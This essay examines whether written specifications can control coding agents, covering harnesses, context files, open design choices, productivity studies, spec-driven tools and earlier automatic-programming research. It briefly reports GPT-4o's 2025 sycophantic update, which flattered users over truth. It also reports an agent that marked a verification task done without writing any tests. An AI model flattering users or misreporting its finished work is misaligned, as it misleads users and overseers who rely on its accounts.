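# Specifications as the new source code: can written descriptions reliably control the models that write programs?

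## How a coding agent turns a written description into a program

A software specification, or spec, is a document that says what a program must do and when it counts as correct. The implementation is the code that has to satisfy the spec. For most of the history of computing, a person read the spec and wrote the implementation. Language models now write much of that code, and some engineers argue that specs will therefore replace code as what people write and keep. Whether they can depends on how firmly a spec controls the program the model writes.

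Most specifications are natural-language specifications, written in ordinary prose with no fixed mathematical meaning and now usually kept in a Markdown file (plain text with light formatting marks). A formal specification is written in a logical or mathematical language so that a machine can check a program against it. Pavel Panchekha, who works on formal specifications of web page layouts, gives the Fibonacci numbers as a small example. Three lines of logic define the sequence, and plain recursion, a stored array, a loop over two variables and several matrix methods all satisfy them. The specification determines the numbers but not the method for computing them. Specifications usually leave such choices open, which is mostly welcome because they aren't meant to decide everything.

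A test is a short program that checks one small piece of the specified behavior. It runs part of the implementation on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.

A natural-language specification can be a single sentence, such as "retry a failed request up to five times, waiting longer each time" for a program that talks to other computers over a network. A developer could give that sentence to a colleague, and can now also give it to a coding agent, a language model that reads files, edits code, runs commands and repeats these steps until it judges the task finished.

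### One run, step by step

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agent systems and describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the conventional software that builds the model's input, runs the commands the model returns and repeats these steps in a loop. The smallest harness in the study, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of Python. It calls the model, runs the returned command, appends the output to the conversation and repeats. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has about 1.1 million lines, but most of the code in the commercial systems is for safety, the user interface and extensions.

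A run begins with the prompt, the text that the model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the parts of a Codex prompt in order: general instructions and a list of tools, a description of the agent's permissions, the user's standing instructions, and the current folder and command shell. The sentence that the developer typed comes last, and it may well be the shortest item in a long prompt that the developer mostly did not write.

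The standing instructions come largely from context files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent loads when it starts work in a project. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, an open format with no required fields. The samples on its website include commands for installing and testing the project, a preference for single quotation marks, and an instruction to fix errors "until the whole suite is green". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, looks for CLAUDE.md files in the folder where the developer started it and in every folder above. It joins these files, starting with the outermost folder, and adds files from subfolders only when it reads something there, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. It can also read an AGENTS.md in place of a CLAUDE.md, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

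When two of these files conflict, the AGENTS.md convention gives precedence to the one nearest the edited code, and anything the user types in the chat overrides them all. A compiler would enforce such a rule, but Claude Code puts both instructions in the same prompt. Anthropic describes the files as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between contradictory rules.

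The model answers the prompt with text, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a structured request to the harness to run a command, open a file or replace some lines. The model also plans through text and tool calls. Codex has a tool that only updates a task plan, and Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores the project and proposes steps without editing the source. The plan becomes part of the conversation, and the model can revise it at any later step. Given the retry sentence, an agent would probably search the project for the code that sends requests, open two or three files, write a loop with a delay and run the tests.

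Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces a complete run that starts with a prompt to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. On the first turn, the model calls a tool to run the test suite, and the harness returns three failures. On the second, the model reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its fourth reply reports the fix in one sentence and contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

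A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long conversation approaches that limit, the harness replaces it with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and recommends putting anything that has to persist in CLAUDE.md. A specification given only in a chat message can therefore lose some of its clauses partway through the work.

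Nothing in the basic stop rule compares the program with the specification. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Barbaste and colleagues found much the same condition in most of the eleven systems they studied, with different limits and checks added. Google's Gemini CLI stops after 100 turns by default. Aider, an older open-source agent, looks for failing tests and errors that an automatic code checker can spot, and sends the model back to work up to three times. Hermes, from the company Nous Research, has a stricter guard. If the model changes code and tries to finish without fresh evidence that the code works, the harness can refuse the final answer and continue the run. But even this guard detects only that some check took place, not whether the check had anything to do with what the developer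 meant.

### Why a model is not a compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Programmers rarely read its output, and advocates of specifications often ask why anyone should read a model's output either.

Compilers guarantee less than people imagine, but they meet that guarantee more reliably. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the software security firm Trail of Bits, points out that a compiler translates a program faithfully, mistakes included, and does not try to prove it correct. The developers of CompCert, a compiler for the C language, stated this faithfulness as a theorem and gave a computer-checked proof that covers most of the compiler. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, whenever the compiler produces machine-level code without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of that code is one of the possible observable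 behaviours of the source program. Observable behaviour covers the program's inputs and outputs and whether and how it ends, but not its running time or memory use.

Compilers fill gaps too. The C language leaves open the order in which a program evaluates the parts of some expressions, and the compiler may choose any order. But the language definition specifies where the gaps are, and everywhere else the compiler must either preserve the program's meaning or refuse to compile it. Ordinary compilers do break this rule. CompCert cites a test campaign that reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and in which every compiler tested silently produced wrong code at least once. These errors were recognisable as bugs because the output contradicted the source program's fixed meaning.

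A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a set of likely candidates. The resulting program is therefore one sample from the many that could plausibly follow the prompt. Trail of Bits treats this nondeterminism as fundamental. The essay *Nondeterminism's not the problem* disputes that, and its argument is stronger. A compiler that assigned processor registers at random would emit different machine code every time, and all of it would be correct. A developer can mostly switch off a model's randomness and get the same program on every run, but has no more reason to trust that program. Java programmers can rely on an 892-page language specification that defines what every construct means, while prompt writers have no equivalent.

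*Djinnlang* (2026) supports this diagnosis from the opposite direction. In this experimental language, the programmer writes only specifications, and a model supplies the code and the proofs. Every function's specification must come with a proof that it is unambiguous, so the model has no leeway over what the program means and nobody needs to read the generated code. However, the proofs and implementations take considerable resources to produce for now. By the paper's own account, the distinction between a specification language and a programming language also all but disappears, so someone who wanted to get away from programming languages may feel they are still using one.

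### Seven open choices in one sentence

Ordinary prose comes with no such proof. The retry sentence contains at least seven open choices, which are decisions about the program's behaviour that the specification does not settle.

| Open choice | One program that fits | Another that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether five includes the first attempt | Five requests in all | One request, then five retries |
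| First delay | A tenth of a second | One second |
| Growth of the delay | One second more each time | Double each time |
| Cap on the delay | No upper limit | Never more than ten seconds |
| Random variation | Every client waits the same time | Each delay varies at random |
| Which errors to retry | Every failure | Only failures likely to pass, such as a timeout |
| Payments | Retry like anything else | Never retry automatically |

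AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is inconsistent about whether a limit on attempts includes the first one, even within a single product. AWS warns that in Boto3, its library for Python programmers, the setting for maximum attempts includes the initial request if the developer puts it in a configuration file but excludes it if the developer puts it in a Config object in the code. A value of three therefore allows up to three requests in the first case and up to four in the second. The defaults also differ between services. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives a general default of three attempts, but four, with a shorter starting delay, for clients of its DynamoDB database.

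How the wait between retries grows also matters. Starting from one second, five waits add up to 15 seconds if each is a second longer than the last, and 31 seconds if each is twice as long. The most expensive choice is whether to retry payments. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the program registers a failure and tries again, and the customer pays twice. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* lists retrying calls that are not idempotent (calls that have a different effect when made twice than when made once) as a common mistake that leads to duplicated results.

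Two of the choices, capping the delay and randomizing it, conflict with a literal reading of "waiting longer each time." A delay stops growing when it reaches its cap, and a random delay can be shorter than the one before. Yet the standard retry mode that AWS recommends randomizes its delays so that many clients don't return to an overloaded server at the same instant. A short phrase in a specification can therefore leave too much undecided and still rule out behavior that most developers would be glad to have.

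With only two options for each of the seven choices, there are already 128 different programs. If a specification leaves n independent choices open, and the agent settles each as the author wanted with probability p, it produces the program the author had in mind with probability pⁿ. For ten choices, this is 35% when p = 0.9 and 90% when p = 0.99. Settling nine of the ten choices in writing would also raise the probability to 90%, even if p stayed at 0.9. A hundred open choices is not many for a real application, and with that many, even p = 0.99 gives only 37%.

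These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Real choices are rarely independent. An agent that adopts a well-known retry library wholesale settles most of the seven at once and tends to get them right or wrong together, so the true figure can be well above the product. Some choices also matter far more than others. An author may care a great deal about the payments and not at all about the first delay.

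### What reliable control requires

We can separate three collections of programs: those the author would accept, those the text permits, and those the model tends to produce. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) sets up the problem in nearly the same way, but with a single intended program. The retry example needs a collection of intended programs because its author would accept many different delays.

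A written description reliably controls the result when the model produces only programs that the description permits, and the description permits only programs that its author would accept. Any choice the model then makes about details the description leaves open will be acceptable. This is a stricter standard than getting a good program. A model may write a program that leaves payments unchanged because most of the code it was trained on does so. The author will be satisfied, but the description did not cause that result, and the next version of the model may write something different.

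A description fails to control the agent when it permits programs that the author does not want. The double charge is one example, and even an agent that follows the text exactly could produce it. The risk remains unless the author changes the text or the agent gets the missing information from another source.

It also fails when the model doesn't follow the text. Suppose the developer adds "never retry a payment" to a context file, but the agent retries payments anyway, because another file contradicts the line or because the model gave it too little weight. The specification was sufficient in that case, and more detail about payments might not help.

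Either fault is easy to repair once somebody notices it, so the lasting damage comes from faults that go unnoticed. Running the same prompt several times and looking for disagreement does not reliably expose a gap in the description. Richter and Papadakis tested this method on versions of 378 short Python problems with deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. They drew ten programs per problem from each of three models and compared how the programs behaved on the benchmark's own test inputs. Depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the problems. All ten were both identical in behaviour and wrong on 23% to 55% of the problems, compared with roughly 10% under the original wording.

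Even that original wording could mislead a model. One problem is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs returned the largest number every time, but the correct answer in the benchmark's tests was the largest whole number. The three models date from 2025 and the tasks are small, so the percentages may not apply to current agents on real projects. The underlying difficulty is less likely to go away with better models, because someone who does not already know the right answer cannot tell whether ten programs that agree have all read the description correctly.

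How much a passing test proves depends on what it checks and where its expected result came from. An agent told to retry a request "up to five times" can easily take that to mean five requests in all and write a test that expects five. The test will pass even if the description meant five retries after the first request, and the agent will accurately report in its closing message that the test passed.

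## The argument that specifications will replace code as the thing people write

Sean Grove, who works at OpenAI on getting models to behave as people intend, argued for specifications in *The New Code*, a talk at an engineering conference (Grove, 2025). He estimated that code is only 10 to 20 percent of the value an engineer provides and that the rest is communication: finding out what users need, agreeing on goals, sharing plans and checking that the finished program helped people. He gave no data for this split, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

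A developer who works by prompting describes an outcome, saves the code the model returns and deletes the prompt. Grove compares this to shredding a program's source and then carefully storing the binary, the machine-readable file that a compiler makes from the source. Programmers normally keep the source because they can use it to make the binary again whenever they need it.

Grove also calls code a "lossy projection" of the specification. A programmer who decompiles a binary gets something like source code, but without comments or helpful variable names, and has to guess why the program works as it does. Ordinary source code loses information in a similar way, because even good code leaves out most of the goals behind it. A compiler can turn one source file into programs for several kinds of processor. Similarly, a "sufficiently robust" specification could yield versions in several programming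 languages, along with documentation, tutorials and even podcasts, though Grove doesn't say how robust it would have to be.

### The Model Spec example

The talk's main example is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, rather than a specification for a program. It is written in Markdown, so lawyers and policy staff can edit it alongside engineers. Each clause has an identifier, such as sy73 in Coconote's transcript of the talk, *Importance of Specifications in AI Development*. A separate file with that name contains difficult prompts that test whether a model follows the clause. OpenAI can also train models on such a document. In deliberative alignment, a model answers difficult prompts, a second model grades each answer against the specification, and training reinforces the answers that score well.

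In 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. In Grove's example, a user complained that the model flattered people at the expense of the truth, and the model praised the user's insight. The Model Spec had included an instruction not to be sycophantic since its first release, so anyone could see that the behavior was a bug rather than a policy. OpenAI withdrew the update.

Here the Model Spec was useful as a standard for judging the model, but it had not controlled the model's behavior, even though the clause was short, public and, by Grove's account of how the Model Spec works, backed by test prompts. Grove also compares the Model Spec to the US Constitution, which needs courts to decide cases its drafters did not foresee. That comparison fits natural-language specifications better than the one with source code, because a compiler has no equivalent of a court.

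In the 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who coined the term "vibe coding" for programming by loose prompts, described language models as a new kind of computer that people program in English. In *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026), an interview hosted by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Karpathy said that people have to be in charge of the specification and should work with the agent to make it very detailed. The reason was a mistake the agent made in MenuGen, Karpathy's app for illustrating restaurant menus. It credited purchases by matching the email address on a customer's payment account to the one on their login, which fails when the two differ. Unlike Grove, Karpathy would let the agent write much of the document while the person supervises and makes the main design decisions.

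### The argument, step by step

We can set out the full argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Code is becoming cheap to produce.
2. Nobody can recover the intent behind a program from its code alone.
3. A specification outlives the model that implements it.
4. So the valuable work moves to specifications, and to the architecture documents that describe how the parts of a system fit together.

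Grove argues directly that code loses the intent behind it, and mostly assumes that code is easy to produce. The claim that specifications outlive models is implicit in the idea that one source can produce many outputs.

### How cheap code has become

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they enter the product. The average active developer opened 44.3 of them in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

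How much of this increase AI caused is less certain. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across the whole company at once, and the data cannot show whether AI caused it. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but the estimated gain in older ones was only 12% and statistically uncertain.

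The code was cheap mainly because it took little of developers' time. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the AI cost of each pull request rose more than tenfold, to about $20. That is still little compared with an engineer's salary.

The larger burden fell on reviewers. The company's pull requests roughly tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, and AI took over much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers did not revert a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure misses undiscovered defects.

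*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar drop-off between writing code and releasing it among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Together, AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by only 30%. Eastwood explained in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a report for MIT Sloan in September 2026, that the release figure leaves out agents that work unattended because they cannot publish software themselves. But the pattern also appears with agents that work alongside a developer, which raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%. App stores also gained many new apps, but use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

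Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks in the work that people still do. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25, which is low. A simplified version of their model shows what that implies. Suppose shipped software Y depends equally on code X and human effort H, and that all three start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25,

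Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises Y by 21%, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, and the real model chains several such stages.

So code has become easy to produce, as the argument assumes, but that doesn't establish that specifications are now the scarce part. Both studies found a shortage that comes after the code is written, and neither measured the time people spent on specifications. These results fit Karpathy's remark in a post that ordinary software automates what people can specify, while trained models automate what they can verify. If checking is the scarce part, a specification is valuable to the extent that it makes the program easier to check.

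### What code leaves out, and what it adds

Grove is right that code doesn't record the reasons behind it. Suppose a program never retries a failed payment. The code alone may not show whether its author wanted to prevent double charges or never thought about retries. The next developer needs to know which before changing it.

Some tools can write a specification from existing code. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Birgitta Böckeler (2025), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes using one from the company Tessl on a JavaScript file. But such a tool can only describe what the code does, so if the code charges some customers twice, the specification may well list the double charge as a requirement.

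A specification doesn't automatically record intent either. "Retry a failed request up to five times" doesn't explain why the limit is five. Someone has to write the reasons down, and they could do that in a comment beside the code.

A deeper problem with comparing generated code to a binary is that the code contains decisions that appear nowhere else. Programmers can throw a binary away because the source settles nearly everything they care about in it. The retry sentence left at least seven choices open, and a working program has to settle all of them. A team that kept the sentence and deleted the code would lose those decisions, including any that its customers had come to rely on. A team maintaining the program needs the code for these decisions and the specification for the reasons, which are lost in the translation to code.

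### Outliving the model

Models and tools do change quickly. In the 28 months that He and colleagues studied, the company replaced one coding tool with another and three major models came out. A Markdown file would survive those changes, but so would the code. The core of the company's product dates from 2012.

The durability of a specification is therefore an advantage only if a new model can turn the old text into a program that the author would still accept. Böckeler generated code several times from one Tessl specification and got different results, so she made the text more and more specific to reduce the variation. A specification can also become outdated, since one that spells out every step for a weaker model may be mostly unnecessary for its successor.

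That possibility leads to the opposite prediction, that better models will infer more and need shorter specifications. Karpathy provides some of the best evidence for this, despite wanting detailed specifications. A conventional installer is a script with separate steps for many kinds of computer. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Karpathy prefers text that the user pastes into an agent, which inspects the machine and works out the details. Karpathy also no longer remembers the small differences between programming libraries, because the agent handles them. In an extreme case, there is no program to specify. Karpathy concluded that MenuGen shouldn't exist after finding that an image model could draw the dishes directly onto a photo of the menu.

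François Zaninotto, who runs the software company Marmelab, reports a similar experience in *Spec-Driven Development: The Waterfall Strikes Back*. Zaninotto built a 3D sculpting tool with Claude Code in about ten hours without writing a specification. Zaninotto often gave short, vague instructions and corrected the program whenever the agent misunderstood or an idea turned out to be poor.

A better model is more likely to settle an open choice as the author wanted, and we saw that raising this probability, p, can do as much as settling most of the choices in writing. The improvement should be greatest where the usual answer is right, such as adding random variation to retry delays, and smallest where the answer depends on something only the author knows, such as a promise the company has made to one customer. The agent can ask about the promise, but a person still has to supply the answer,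 which is itself part of the specification.

The prediction is therefore probably right about technique and wrong about decisions particular to a business. The total length of a specification is harder to predict, because people give better models bigger jobs. Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, writes in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall* that the largest gains in speed now come from letting agents work alone for long periods. If nobody is there to answer an agent's questions, the specification has to cover more of them in advance.

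### Why architecture documents are said to matter more

Many of the decisions a model cannot infer concern the whole system. *Harness engineering: leveraging Codex in an agent-first world* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how an OpenAI team met this problem while building an internal product without writing any code by hand. The team began with an empty repository in August 2025. Five months later, Codex had written about a million lines, including tests and documentation, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. OpenAI estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

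Lopopolo blames the slow early progress on an underspecified environment, not on the model. Codex can use only what it can read during a run, so an agreement engineers reach in a chat thread has no effect until someone adds it to the repository. Codex also copies patterns it finds in existing code, including bad ones. For a while, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the results.

This copying is the best reason to value architecture documents above descriptions of single features. An error in a feature's description mostly affects that feature, which an agent can easily rewrite. Without a rule on which parts of the system may depend on which, every run can add tangled dependencies that later runs will copy. OpenAI's team therefore fixed the order of the layers within each business area, from data types to the user interface, and allowed dependencies in only one direction. It left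 most choices inside those boundaries to Codex. Lopopolo remarks that companies usually postpone such strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers.

The team first put its guidance in one large AGENTS.md file. This failed because the file left less room for the task and the code, went out of date, and marked so many rules as important that none stood out. The team replaced it with about 100 lines that direct the agent to a folder of architecture documents, product specifications and plans.

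But Lopopolo says that documentation alone does not keep such a codebase coherent. The team also used automatic checkers that reject code that breaks the order of the layers, and their error messages include instructions for fixing it. When a written rule proved too weak, the team turned it into code. The experiment is therefore good evidence for deciding on an architecture early, and weaker evidence that prose can make an agent follow one.

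OpenAI also sells Codex and had no second team building the same product by hand for comparison. The project started from nothing, and a study by He and colleagues found much smaller gains in older code. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well the architecture of a fully generated system will hold up over years.

### Three levels of spec-driven development

Spec-driven development means writing a specification first and having a coding agent implement it. People use the term for quite different practices, which Böckeler sorts into three levels by what happens to the specification afterwards.

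| Level | Once the feature works | What people edit later |
|---|---|---|
| Spec-first | The team can discard the specification | The code, guided by a new specification for each change |
| Spec-anchored | The team keeps the specification and updates it | The specification and the code |
| Spec-as-source | The specification is the main source file | Only the specification |

Only spec-as-source does what Grove's argument recommends. A spec-first team keeps the code and may throw the specification away, which is close to the habit Grove complains about. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development: From Code to Contract*, points out that spec-as-source is already normal in some industries. Automotive engineers model control systems in a tool called Simulink and generate certified C code that nobody edits by hand. But unlike a page of Markdown, a Simulink model is precise enough for engineers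 to simulate and test before they generate any code.

Amazon's Kiro, a code editor, leads the developer through three Markdown documents. The first lists requirements as user stories ("As a customer, I want…"), each with acceptance criteria that state a starting situation, an event and the expected result. The second describes the design, which in Böckeler's trial included components, data models, error handling and testing strategy. The third divides the work into tasks, each marked with the numbers of the requirements it addresses. The developer runs the tasks one at a time and reviews the changes. Böckeler classes Kiro as mostly spec-first because she found no explanation of how to reuse the requirements after the task is finished.

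GitHub's Spec Kit adds a set of commands to the developer's existing coding agent. The developer begins with a "constitution", a file of principles that apply to every change. One command then turns a prompt into a detailed specification, a second writes a technical plan, and a third breaks the plan into tasks, which the agent implements. People are supposed to review and refine the documents at each stage. The files contain checklists for unanswered questions and violations of the constitution, but the model itself interprets them, so they guarantee nothing. GitHub calls its specifications living documents, but Böckeler noticed that Spec Kit creates a new branch (a separate working copy of the project) for each one, which suggests that a specification lasts only as long as one change.

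Tessl goes furthest toward spec-as-source. In the version Böckeler tried, each specification corresponds to one code file. It describes what the file should do and what it offers to the rest of the program, and contains tags that seem to mark what Tessl should generate and what it should test. A build command produces the code, with a do-not-edit comment at the top.

Böckeler tried the tools in September 2025, when Tessl's framework was still in private beta, and warned that all three were changing fast. Piskala's guide, from January 2026, gives much the same steps for Kiro and Spec Kit and still presents Tessl's approach as an emerging vision. The change since then seems to be that agents work with less supervision. According to Brooker, they increasingly carry out the whole implementation on their own once the specification exists.

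### The waterfall dispute

In the waterfall method of software development, a team finishes the requirements before starting the design, and the design before writing the code. Many teams abandoned waterfall for agile methods, in which they build a little, show it to users and adjust. Zaninotto objects that spec-driven development brings back waterfall, with its large plans full of untested guesses.

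Specification tools can produce a lot of text for small changes. Zaninotto reports that when one developer used Spec Kit to add the current date to a time-tracking app, it produced eight files with 1,300 lines of text. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it wrote four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. She found Spec Kit's documents so repetitive that she would rather have reviewed code. Zaninotto adds that developers have to review code twice, first in the plan and then in the final program, which will still have bugs.

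Brooker answers that people have misunderstood the purpose of specifications, which is to move design decisions out of the code and into words, not to make them all at the start. A team would still begin with incomplete requirements and learn from its users, but it would revise the specification after each lesson and let an agent update the program. In an earlier essay, *On the success of 'natural language programming'*, Brooker describes specifications as loops in which questions and answers make a request more precise. When a customer asks for a daily average, for example, the developer asks whether that means the mean or the median. Software teams have always worked this way, and Brooker makes the same point in reply to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who objected that ordinary language is too imprecise for programming.

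Brooker works for the company that makes Kiro, but the reply answers the charge about timing, because spec-driven development doesn't require a team to finish the document before it runs any code. Zaninotto and Brooker agree that software needs many rounds of correction, but they differ over what a person should correct. Zaninotto gives the agent another short instruction and looks at the program, while Brooker edits a document that will still be there for the next developer.

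Brooker admits that the loop depends on somebody noticing that the current answer is wrong, which sometimes isn't obvious. For programs where exact answers matter, Brooker expects people to keep using conventional code or formal specifications for some parts.

The complaint about volume is harder to answer. A team can revise 1,300 lines repeatedly, but someone has to read them each time, and reviewers' attention ran short at the company that He and colleagues studied. A specification saves that attention only if people who have read it can safely read less of the code. In one of Zaninotto's examples, the task list included verifying the implementation, but the agent marked that task as done without writing any unit tests and left instructions for testing the feature by hand.

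## Earlier attempts to program by writing specifications

People have tried to replace code with descriptions since the 1950s. Engineers called assemblers and compilers "automatic programming" when they were new, as Rich and Waters recall in *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (1992). This first attempt succeeded so completely that the name now sounds odd. Later attempts aimed to move further from code, and most ran into obstacles that matter again for coding agents.

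### Compilers and COBOL

Before compilers, an analyst could draw a program as a flowchart and leave a programmer to translate it by hand into assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions. Compilers ended that division of labor, according to the essay *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*. In Fortran, a scientist wrote formulas and steps, and the compiler chose the instructions. Rich and Waters think this was arguably a bigger advance than anything since, because many scientists no longer had to hire a programmer. Brooks reports in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity.

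The scientist still had to supply the method. Brooks cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who said that "automatic programming" had always been a flattering name for programming in a higher-level language than programmers already had.

COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, came closer to English. A payroll program might contain the line SUBTRACT TAX FROM GROSS-PAY GIVING NET-PAY, which a manager could follow without training. Writing such a line was harder, because the compiler accepted only certain verbs in certain patterns and would have rejected "take the tax off gross pay."

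Rich and Waters later ranked the features that make English useful for describing programs, with vocabulary first because a reader already knows thousands of words. They also considered informality very important, since it lets people start with an almost-right description and correct it. They gave the lowest rank to syntax, which was most of what COBOL had borrowed from English.

### Balzer's attempt to fill the gaps

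In the 1970s, Robert Balzer's group at the University of Southern California also tried to accept informal descriptions. In *Imprecise Program Specification* (1975), Balzer wanted people who knew their field but not programming to describe an application directly to a computer. The test case was a simplified page of English from the manual of a real system that searched incoming messages for keywords ("keys") and sent copies to the right offices.

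Balzer assumed that people leave something out either because it doesn't matter or because they can see only one possible meaning. Simple reasoning should then recover most omissions. For example, one rule assigns the offices listed in a key to the message "if they have not already been assigned." The rule omits what they would have been assigned to, and elsewhere in the text offices belong to keys as well as to messages. But these offices came from the key, so checking whether they belonged to it would be pointless because the answer would always be the same. The missing word must therefore be "message."

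By 1977 the group had a working prototype, which Balzer, Goldman and Wile describe in *Informality in Program Specifications*. It first analyzed the sentences, then worked out the order of the steps, mainly from the rule that one step must produce information before another can use it. Next it ran the draft program on symbols that stood in for real data. At each gap it tried the most likely completion first, and it backed up to try another whenever the result broke a rule about what makes a sensible program. If the rules could not settle an ambiguity, the system asked the user.

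The message example contained about 61 gaps, including 22 incomplete references and 18 missing operands (the things an action applies to). The prototype filled all but one correctly. Its mistake was to send out the copy of each message that the system had stripped of punctuation for the keyword search, instead of the original. The prototype did not account for the possibility that an object's earlier state might be needed.

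The program was still wrong with a success rate of 60 out of 61. For 61 independent choices with p = 60/61, the pⁿ formula from the first section gives only about a 36% chance of getting them all right. The chance would probably have been lower for a new text. Balzer and colleagues warned that new examples kept exposing new problems, which they fixed by adding to the system.

A second example, about scheduling a satellite channel, was more encouraging. The prototype detected that the text didn't explain how to calculate the length of each transmission, an omission that was also in the original manual.

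Both examples required a good deal of human work. No program could yet parse the English, so the researchers marked its structure by hand with nested parentheses. Someone also had to give the system a formal description of the objects in the field and how they relate, a task Balzer and colleagues called arduous and error-prone. By the early 1980s the group was writing specifications in a formal language called Gist and transforming them into programs, as Feather describes in *Specification and Transformation* (1984). In *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming* (1985), Balzer still counted acquiring the specification as part of automatic programming, alongside compiling it.

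The 1975 report also describes a mistake that better parsing would not have prevented. According to the manual, the number of copies an office receives "is a function of" whether the office has to act on the message or only needs the information. The system treated this as the only factor, but the manual's author meant that other things could also affect the number. Balzer expected people to discover the error only by watching the finished program run.

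### Dijkstra's argument for narrow interfaces

In the late 1970s, Dijkstra argued in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* that English input would probably not make programmers' lives easier even if a machine could accept it. Critics of coding agents still use this argument in 2026.

Dijkstra pointed out that communicating across an interface takes work, so a bad interface can add to the work on both sides. Engineers had learned this from experience and had come to prefer narrow interfaces, which restrict what can pass from one side to the other. Supporters of English input admitted that the machine would have to do more, and concluded that people would have to do less. That follows only if the interface between them divides a fixed amount of work.

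A programming language is a narrow interface. Formal texts have to follow only a few simple rules, which exclude many kinds of nonsense. If a programmer misspells a variable's name, many compilers will report an error instead of producing a program that gives wrong answers. English has no such check, and Dijkstra thought its "naturalness" came down to how easily we can use it to say things that are not obviously nonsense. Writing in English saves effort at first, but the writer needs that effort later to work out what the text means, and without an error message, nobody has to do that work.

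Dijkstra argues from the history of mathematics that Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, and that the modern civilized world could emerge only thanks to the formal symbols that Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and later Boole gave Western Europe. This very compressed history supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted, because mathematicians gained enormously from symbols but still write their proofs largely in prose. Hillel Wayne, a specialist in formal specification, remarks in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* that formal proofs about code are often more rigorous than the ones most mathematicians write. He has also seen estimates that about 20% of published proofs contain errors, which somewhat supports Dijkstra's low opinion of verbal precision.

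Dijkstra suspected that machines that accept ordinary language would be as hard to use as to build, and language models make it possible to test his argument on programs. It looks wrong for small programs whose behavior is easy to see. Zaninotto's vague instructions produced a sculpting tool in about ten hours, and anyone using such a tool can see most of its faults. Dijkstra's argument is much stronger for the retry sentence from the first section, because neither the sentence nor a quick trial of the program would show that it can charge a customer twice.

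Coding agents have also kept the narrow interface, but it now lies between the model and the compiler. The developer writes prose, the model turns it into code in an ordinary programming language, and the compiler applies its usual rules to that code. The step from prose to code has no such protection, so the model can misread the prose and still produce a legal program.

Some tools have begun to narrow that step as well. For example, Kiro's acceptance criteria follow a fixed pattern. Dijkstra predicted something like this. He guessed that if people had only ever been able to instruct computers in their native languages, computer science would consist mainly of attempts to get from those languages to a well-defined formal system, which he thought might take a few thousand years.

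### Why the specification cannot be finished first

In the early 1980s, many software engineers wanted to settle what a program should do before deciding how it would do it. Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, argued that this cannot work because the limits of the available technology may force changes to the specification, and implementation choices may suggest additions to it.

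An example from Rich and Waters fits the first reason. They describe in English a function that reads an octal number (one with only the digits 0 to 7) and returns its value, or −1 if the text contains anything else. The description omits numbers too large for the machine to store, and their Pascal program lets these overflow, which can produce a wrong value without warning. The specification needs another clause, but a writer who isn't thinking about how computers store numbers is unlikely to notice the omission. The retry sentence can illustrate the second reason. A developer may adopt an existing library, find that it randomizes the delays, and decide that every client should do the same.

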